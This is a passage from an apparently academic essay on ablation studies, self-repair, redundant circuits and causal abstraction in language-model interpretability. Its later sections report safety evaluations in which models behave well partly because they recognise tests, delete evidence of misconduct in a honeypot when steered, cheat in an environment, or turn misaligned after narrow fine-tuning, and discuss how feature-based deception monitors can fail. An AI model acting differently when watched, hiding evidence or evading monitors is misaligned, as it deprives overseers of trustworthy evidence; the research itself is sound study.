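interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

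A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would miss this and report that neither unit matters.

### Parallel parts, backups and occasional parts

If ablating a part has no apparent effect, the part may be working in parallel with another, as one kidney does with the other. Both parts contribute in the undamaged system, so the ordinary behaviour includes them both.

An ablation may have no effect because a backup component starts contributing only after the damage. Suppose the output is a + (1 − a) × b. While a is 1, the second term is zero, so b contributes only when a is removed. The ordinary process from prompt to answer therefore doesn't include b's contribution. At most, b is part of the model's disposition to keep answering correctly when damaged.

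A model may also use a part only on some inputs. If it relies on part a for English prompts and part b for French ones, ablating b has no effect on English prompts, and b is part of the behaviour only when the prompt is French. The dictionary elements that pick out the name in the Mary and John task may be an example, since Li and Subramani found that they vary from sentence to sentence. Likewise, if ablating a supposed deception feature has no effect, the model may still use that feature on prompts that weren't tested.

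A wider range of prompts can reveal an occasional part, but ablations alone may not distinguish parallel parts from backups:

| Treatment | Output if it is the larger of a and b | Output if it is a + (1 − a) × b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a | 1 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what b contributes while a is still there.

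### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small has backup attention heads, which do not normally move the right name to the output but start doing so when researchers knock out the regular name movers. Their MLP results also show that the small effects of single ablations need not add up to a small effect. The model could still do the task without any single one of the 11 MLPs after the first layer, but it could not do the task at all once the researchers had removed all 11.

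In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, when it completed factual statements such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond. For the replacements, they used activations from 15 other prompts (resample ablation).

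If an ablation also disrupts later layers, its total effect should be at least as large as its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. It also made some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lower it less. Both changes made up for part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain this.

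Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and in models of several sizes and families. They compared the change in the model's output with the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 2 to a token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the self-repair is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One experiment measured self-repair in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, averaging over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

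### How much is normalisation, and how much is compensation?

Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Ablating a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to this rescaling and partly to a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is ablated.

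In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much more important the eight known backup heads became. When they repeated this with normalisation fixed at its usual values, about 80% of the increase remained, so rescaling by normalisation accounts for roughly a fifth of it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the share due to rescaling at no more than 4.5% in four newer models with seven to nine billion parameters. However, its experiments reversed a signal instead of deleting it, and a reversal need not shorten the residual stream, so rescaling could matter more in an ordinary ablation.

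The rest of the repair comes from components that change their output after the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced 39% of the repair in the Mary and John task to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. Other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name after the ablation.

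Gong and colleagues show how effective the compensation is. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was compensating for the loss, they removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had added, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

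### Do the backups really start only after damage?

The eight backups were already contributing 0.57 as a group before anyone removed the name movers, and they contributed more afterwards. At least some of them are therefore part of the ordinary process.

Ahmad and colleagues make a more general argument that self-repair comes from a relationship between components that already exists in the undamaged model. They asked their four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal by a dose λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit supported the right verdict. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

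contribution at dose λ = own + γλ

Here "own" and γ are constants for each unit, apart from a small adjustment for whether the statement is true. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the right verdict more as the core's signal weakened. Seven heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit fitted the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

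This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although it comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. But a straight line doesn't show that a unit was contributing all along. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing at the normal dose, 0.5 when the signal is neutral and 1 when it is reversed. Although the connection exists in the undamaged model, the unit would still be a backup, because it contributes nothing until the signal is reduced and then contributes gradually more.

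Many of the units that Ahmad and colleagues describe were already active before the intervention. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally worked against the right verdict, but its contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. This neuron is part of the ordinary process, as are the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge by making it less confident when it is wrong.

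### What do the theories of constitution say?

If mutual manipulability is necessary as well as sufficient for constitution, the criterion may exclude a real constituent. For example, removing one kidney leaves the regulation of the blood unchanged, so the kidney seems to fail the bottom-up test.

Manipulability alone can't admit the kidney and exclude the generator, so one also has to ask what each part does in the undamaged system. Under Woodward's definition of causation, which Baumgartner and Gebharter quote, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables stay fixed at *some* value. In the network whose output is the larger of a and b, a meets this definition because removing it changes the output when b is fixed at 0. But pure backups meet it too. If the output is a + (1 − a) × b, changing b changes the output when a is fixed at 0. A defender of manipulability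 could reply that Craver's criterion applies only in the conditions relevant to the explanation, which might exclude a damaged system, but that would exclude the kidney again.

Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid the problem by assuming that experimenters have cancelled any compensatory responses, which they describe as a standard requirement of mutual manipulability. Self-repair violates this assumption in an ordinary ablation, because the later heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Researchers can satisfy the assumption by holding the later heads at their normal outputs, but this helps only if another part responds to the damage. For example, when the output is the larger of a and b, and b is 1 before and after a is removed, holding b fixed makes no difference.

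Matched interlevel experiments (MIE) don't settle whether a part is constitutive when removing it has no effect. Craver and colleagues' underlying idea of causal betweenness gives a clearer answer, because it distinguishes a kidney, which lies on the process that regulates the blood, from a backup that contributes nothing and so lies outside the ordinary process.

The no de-coupling theory (NDC) counts both kidneys as constituents, as Baumgartner and Casini point out, and for the same reason it counts both a and b when the output is the larger of the two. If both activations start at 0, switching on either one changes the output without changing the other, so the output is coupled to the pair but not to either activation alone. NDC would also count a pure backup if the relevant causes include interventions on a damaged model, since the two formulas give the same output for every combination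 of 0s and 1s. It would exclude the backup only if researchers limited the causes to those that arise in ordinary use.

### Finding redundant parts

Before looking for redundancy, researchers should check that the ablation removed something. Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for the dose that results from setting a neuron to the value v:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two matching statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Replacing the 6 with the mean, 5, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with a 6 from another true statement leaves the dose at 1, so that ablation has no effect because the neuron's value hasn't changed.

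If the ablation did remove the signal, redundancy may explain the lack of effect, but it can also be used to explain away any negative result. *Learning from Negative Examples* attributed the lack of effect from clamping four dictionary elements to zero to redundant pathways, but the elements might equally have been irrelevant. Joint ablation can support the redundancy explanation by identifying the other pathway. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Joint ablation also needs to be compared with ablating random sets of the same size, because removing enough components will damage almost any behaviour.

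Another remedy is to hold later components at their normal outputs during the ablation, or to measure only the direct effect, which excludes their responses. Both methods can hide real contributions. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small affect the answer mainly by influencing the name movers, so holding the name movers fixed would hide most of that effect. Ahmad and colleagues add that the usual way of reading direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

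Joint ablation avoids this problem in principle, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Mueller and colleagues note that n neurons can form 2ⁿ combinations. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The three name movers and eight backups are one of more than nine quadrillion possible groups of 11 heads.

Measurements on the undamaged model can't always narrow the search. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same single-ablation effect and the same derivative (the rate at which the output changes with the unit). For example, when a and b are both 1 in the formula a + (1 − a) × b, neither removing b nor changing it slightly affects the output, just as if b were connected to nothing.

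Their own method starts from a set of components already known to be important. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head before and after removing that set, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by single ablations of the undamaged model.

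The method did less well when Gong and colleagues tried it on eight other models, using a task that involves continuing repeated text. Adding the heads it selected improved the circuit more than adding random heads in all eight models, but more than adding the next-strongest heads of the relevant type in only five.

The ranking also depends on having the right starting set. When Gong and colleagues began with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking did no better than chance at identifying the backups. If two parts can each fully replace the other, ablating either one alone has no effect, so single ablations can't provide a starting set.

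## Can different internal explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. If two parts of the model can each produce the behaviour alone, a circuit that contains only one of them passes this test perfectly, whichever one it is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, gives a very small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A proposed circuit treats every unit outside it as 0, which leads to these predictions:

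| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the circuits match the network on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, because the two units are interchangeable. Setting one unit at a time rules out both of these, since only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

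### An exhaustive search

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside each possible circuit and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each unit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits averaging about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

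A single unit can match more than one logic gate. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if a researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues swapped activations between runs to see whether the network responded as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and groups of units, including some for each algorithm.

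These totals overstate how many explanations conflict. For example, the whole network counts as a perfect circuit, and it contains every other circuit. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms or locations. Many of the explanations they found are still incompatible by this definition.

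As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though adding more than four gates made no significant further difference. Language models may therefore have fewer valid explanations, since they use the same parameters for many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

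### Living without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including the pragmatic one of accepting any explanation that helps people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer, but a claim about constitution is supposed to identify what the behaviour consists of, so two incompatible explanations can't both be right.

Researchers could instead adopt stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit would be enough, and ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation for having one more unit. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. In the two-unit example, this would rule out the circuit with only A, because B also affects the output. They also suggest testing explanations against many complementary criteria,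 which can distinguish rival explanations if they differ on at least one criterion.

A unique explanation may also be unattainable. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't separate the candidate explanations report all of them. For example, researchers who tested the two-unit network only on ordinary inputs should report that either pathway is sufficient, not that A is the mechanism.

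### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed system carries out a simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, which they are if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm uses two intermediate variables. P₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 otherwise, P₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is yes if P₁ = P₂.

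Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that does this task with objects coded as numbers. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by 0. Both units are 0 when the objects match; otherwise, exactly one is above 0. Together, the two units therefore realise P₁, which is 1 when their activations are equal.

To test this, a researcher can run the network on a first pair that doesn't match and a second pair that does, so that the answer is no. The researcher then replaces the two units' activations with their values from a run in which the first pair matches. In the algorithm, this would change P₁ from 0 to 1 and the answer to yes, so the network should now answer yes too. More generally, let L be the network and H the algorithm, let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate interventions.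 For every permitted intervention i, causal abstraction requires that:

τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Like other forms of activation patching, interchange interventions are a more demanding test than ablation.

In trained networks, the variables rarely correspond to individual neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others failed to match this algorithm to sets of neurons in a network trained on the task. They succeeded once they rotated a layer's coordinates, so that each variable corresponded to directions instead of neurons.

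### Is causal abstraction a form of constitution?

The relation between P₁ and the two units resembles constitution. P₁ can't change unless at least one of the two activations changes, so it supervenes on them. The activations don't cause P₁, just as a vector's numbers don't cause its strength along a direction. Causal abstraction also avoids the problem of fat-handed interventions on wholes, because it treats a change in P₁ as just a change in the activations that realise it. The intervention therefore doesn't need separate paths to P₁ and the activations.

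Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as an account of how a system implements a computation, which they regard as a kind of causal explanation. It supports a claim about constitution only if we also assume that the algorithm correctly describes the process from input to answer. The two units would then realise one step of that process and so be among its constituents. Whether this assumption is true depends partly on the translation τ, and the general theory puts few limits on τ.

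Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementation is trivial if it requires only some mapping between a system's states and a computation's states, because such mappings are very easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal structure as the computation. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this requirement.

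Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the requirement is still too weak if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer's activations preserve all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
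- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations encode the input, so a complex enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and then produce activations that make the network give the required answer. A match between the algorithm and the network therefore shows very little about how the network computes the answer on its own.

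Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that a network can pass the test without solving the task. They used a version of the Mary and John task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random parameters.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone can find it. On the task with two pairs, even the flexible mapping stayed near 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. On the names task, a mapping trained with one set of names did poorly on different names, so it had apparently memorised the names instead of finding a variable that the model uses in general.

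### Which mappings should count?

Allowing only simple mappings is the obvious remedy, but it may not fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings, such as rotations, came close to a perfect match on the names task only in the fully trained model, and that their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This is consistent with the model gradually learning the algorithm. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even they may perform part of the computation.

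A linear restriction also excludes anything a network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because allowing non-linear mappings makes the test trivial and forbidding them may hide real variables. Small recurrent networks clearly represent some variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable represented this way in a large pretrained language model, so for now the restriction may exclude little in those models.

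Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the theorem's conclusion. They say that a network can implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, but that only some of these implementations are good explanations. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who uses the algorithm with P₁ and P₂ should also manage the task with arrows pointing up and down, if she can tell the arrows apart. The mapping that didn't work on new names fails this kind of test.

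This answer works well for explanation, but it weakens claims about constitution. If the right mapping depends on what researchers want to predict, then which activations realise P₁ also depends on that. A realist could reply that whether a mapping works on new cases is still a fact about the network, and that researchers' interests only determine which facts they look for. On either view, a high score on the original prompts isn't enough to show which activations realise P₁.

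Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the most concise explanation among those that are faithful enough. They divide the length of a full description into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Their version of faithfulness applies to each component, so an explanation that is wrong about the parts is unfaithful even if it is right about the whole. They also want explanations to be as complete as possible, so a researcher can't shorten one by leaving out a working part. But they concede that the length of an explanation depends on the interpreter's background and goals. Brevity is at best indirect evidence of how a network works. The best reason to give it some weight is that neural networks seem to learn in ways that favour compressible solutions, as Geiger and colleagues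 note.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Interpretability methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these explanations dead salmon artefacts, and those found in Sutter and colleagues' random language models are examples. The name refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

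The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well. Even 20 copies are enough to reach 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tests this on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the individual words and survives random processing.

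These experiments didn't involve ablation. A fully random network is usually too easy a comparison for an ablation, because it can't perform the behaviour and removing a feature therefore has nothing to disrupt. Some of the paper's other comparisons would be more useful, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained model. Makelov and colleagues' test with random MLP weights was a control of this kind.

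If a method scores better on a trained network than on a random one, its finding depends on what the network learned, but the trained network can still contain several rival circuits. The paper gives two reasons. The main problem for probes and dictionaries is underspecification, which means that the data fit many explanations, and the remedy is to restrict which ones are admissible. Ablation needs a wider range of interventions because it suffers mainly from overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

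### One refusal direction or several?

Research on refusal shows how a claim that a single feature is unique can fail. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in the residual stream mediates language models' refusals. Removing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another. They also found cones in which every direction affects refusal. They point out that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because intervening on one can affect the other through later layers.

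*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests too vague to answer. The overlap between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Steering along any of them still had almost the same effect on the refusal rate, though the style of the refusals differed. Removing the direction for safety refusals suppressed those refusals but left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in several other categories.

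The later work is consistent with the claim that the original direction is causally relevant to refusal, and Joad and colleagues confirm that a direction close to it has a large effect. But the later work undermines the claim that the original direction is the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues show that other directions can affect refusals of the same harmful requests, and Joad and colleagues show that the safety direction doesn't account for every kind of refusal.

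Neither study shows that each new direction is a separate constituent. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that change refusal, and such a search can find pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Steering along different directions could also have similar effects because those directions feed into one later mechanism. Joad and colleagues found some support for this idea when they analysed dictionary elements, since many kinds of refusal shared a core of elements alongside more specialised ones.

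Even if researchers agree on which activation matters, they may disagree about what it encodes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a method from Anthropic that translates activations into English and back. In one experiment, researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They then steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, and its answers changed. The researchers took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could just as well represent the task's instructions or a disposition towards certain answers, since steering would have the same effect in each case.

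### Can several descriptions be correct?

A pluralist would say that different explanations of a network can all be correct. For example, one could explain how GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentence by describing a procedure that eliminates the repeated name, the attention heads that carry out that procedure, or the arithmetic inside those heads. These explanations differ in level of detail and don't contradict each other.

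Méloux and colleagues accept this kind of pluralism, but they designed their search to exclude it by fixing both the goal and the kind of simplification. Even so, some of the conflicts they found may be only apparent. For example, the unit that adds two inputs distinguishes 0 from higher values, as OR does, and 2 from lower values, as AND does. A network that relied on this unit to compute XOR would need both distinctions, because XOR is 1 only when the sum is 1. The OR and AND interpretations would then each describe part of what the unit does. Different circuits can also rely on largely the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words.

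Pluralism can't reconcile explanations that contradict each other at the same level of detail. In the network where A and B both copy the input, "only A produces the output" and "only B produces the output" can't both be true, and both are false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets researchers choose what to explain, which kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure errors. Once they have chosen, which explanations fit best is an objective question, though there may be a tie. The paper adds that ties matter to realists too, because finding the one true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

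The phrase "the feature that constitutes the behaviour" is therefore hard to defend. The main theories of constitution allow a behaviour to have many constituents, and the no de-coupling theory allows several minimal sets of them. Under pluralism about grain, a head, a direction in its output and the numbers that make up that direction might all be constituents, but listing them as three separate ones would count the same activity more than once. "A constituent at this grain, on these prompts" is a more reasonable claim, though it still requires more than a successful ablation. To justify "the", researchers would also have to show that no other feature at that grain is a constituent, and ablating the first feature provides almost no evidence of that.

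## What would justify a safety conclusion?

AI companies already base parts of their safety assessments on experiments closely related to ablation. The most detailed public example is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on how the company tested the model and what it found. During safety tests, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic therefore needed to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, in which case its good results would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

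### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic's main test set contained 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model is a company's assistant and learns that a compliance scan may expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence first without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned (roughly, unethical) action in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it said it might be in a test.

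The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were elements of a sparse dictionary, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction v by subtracting a fixed multiple of it at every token position:

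h′ = h − cv

This procedure subtracts the same amount everywhere, whereas zero ablation removes however much of a feature is present. If v has length one and the feature's reading is 3, a strength c of 10 changes the reading to −7, while zero ablation would change it to 0. In Craver's terms, the procedure is still an inhibition experiment, but it is not strictly an ablation.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1–5% of the honeypots and at most in 8–9%. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random dictionary elements, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions.

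The results varied a good deal between test sets:

| Test set | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions after suppression | Misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

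The researchers also tried the procedure in longer conversations, with another AI model playing the user. Suppressing several of the directions made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of suppressing random elements. The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic concluded that the model's avoidance of misaligned behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and also described several other interpretations of the results. A direction might represent both the recognition of tests and something ethical, so that suppressing it weakened both. The steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 deleted the evidence in the compliance scenario, it did not reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when models misbehave there without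 steering. In the longer conversations, *saying* that a scenario is a test might prevent misbehaviour, and the internal recognition might have no separate effect. Finally, recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles, without involving any strategy.

Anthropic has reported similar but less detailed findings for later models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing that model's recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

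The effects may be larger in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) changed the prompt rather than the activations. In one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. The added line also changes many activations, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

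In 2025 researchers at OpenAI studied a feature that promotes bad behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow examples of bad conduct, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers compared dictionary elements before and after the fine-tuning and found several that seemed to represent misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly when they steered with it, and its activity helped to predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

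### Four claims

A developer who has suppressed a feature and seen a behaviour change might want to draw any of four conclusions. They need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Suppressing the feature changes the behaviour in the tested setting | An intervention with suitable controls |
| Monitoring | Watching the feature will reveal the behaviour | Recordings that show the feature active whenever the behaviour occurs |
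| Removal | Deleting the feature will remove the behaviour in deployment | A search for backups, and repeated tests on new inputs and after further training |
| Absence | The feature is inactive, so the behaviour is absent | Grounds for excluding every other way of producing the behaviour |

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims with Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung holds claims about association, such as whether an activation predicts refusals. The middle rung holds claims about intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest holds counterfactual claims about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

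A successful intervention does not establish the monitoring claim, which is about association, because a feature can affect a behaviour without predicting it. For example, a feature that is equally active during honest and deceptive answers may be necessary for deception but would be useless for detecting it. A feature can also predict a behaviour without affecting it. GPT-2 small's element 17,491 was an excellent predictor of failure on the Mary and John task, but subtracting it did not correct any of the failures.

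### Does suppressing the feature change the behaviour?

The relevance claim has the best support in the Sonnet 4.5 case, largely because the random elements, like Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances, test whether any change of the same size would have done the same damage.

The random dictionary elements are a weaker control for the four directions that came from pairs of prompts. Anthropic gave all the dictionary elements the same length but did not standardise the length of these four, so the control does not match them in size. One of the four led the model to delete evidence in the compliance scenario.

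The numbers are also small. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on p when researchers have seen no events at all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 100 prompts, a random direction that caused no misaligned actions in the honeypots could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, so it is hard to distinguish from a chosen direction that caused one or two. A rate of 8% or 9% is much harder to attribute to chance. Testing ten random directions helps, but not as much as 900 more prompts would, because Anthropic tested all ten on the same scenarios.

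Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without badly garbling the model's output. This makes sense for a stress test, which aims to find out how badly the model can behave, but it probably exaggerates how much recognising tests normally affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic also scaled the dictionary elements to the size of the residual stream, not to the range of values each one takes on natural prompts. We therefore can't be sure that the experiment meets the matching condition, and the strongest effects may come from states the model never reaches without steering.

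### Will watching the feature reveal the behaviour?

Anthropic also tested a form of the monitoring claim, on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 that misbehaved slightly more often. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the four dictionary elements that had become more active on such scenarios during training predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly.

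A feature's activity during a response may just reflect what the model has already written, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only activations on the prompt. The predictions became even weaker. Anthropic concluded that the elements account for a small but nonzero share of the variation in behaviour. So suppressing a feature can change how a model behaves even if the feature would make a poor monitor.

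Even an accurate monitor can be hard to use when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives in 100 out of 100,000 answers, and a feature is active in 90% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones. A monitor based on this feature will flag 90 deceptive answers and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags will be correct. Among the answers it doesn't flag, ten will be deceptive, or about one in 9,500. The monitor is useful because it makes undetected deception roughly ten times rarer, but it doesn't rule out deception.

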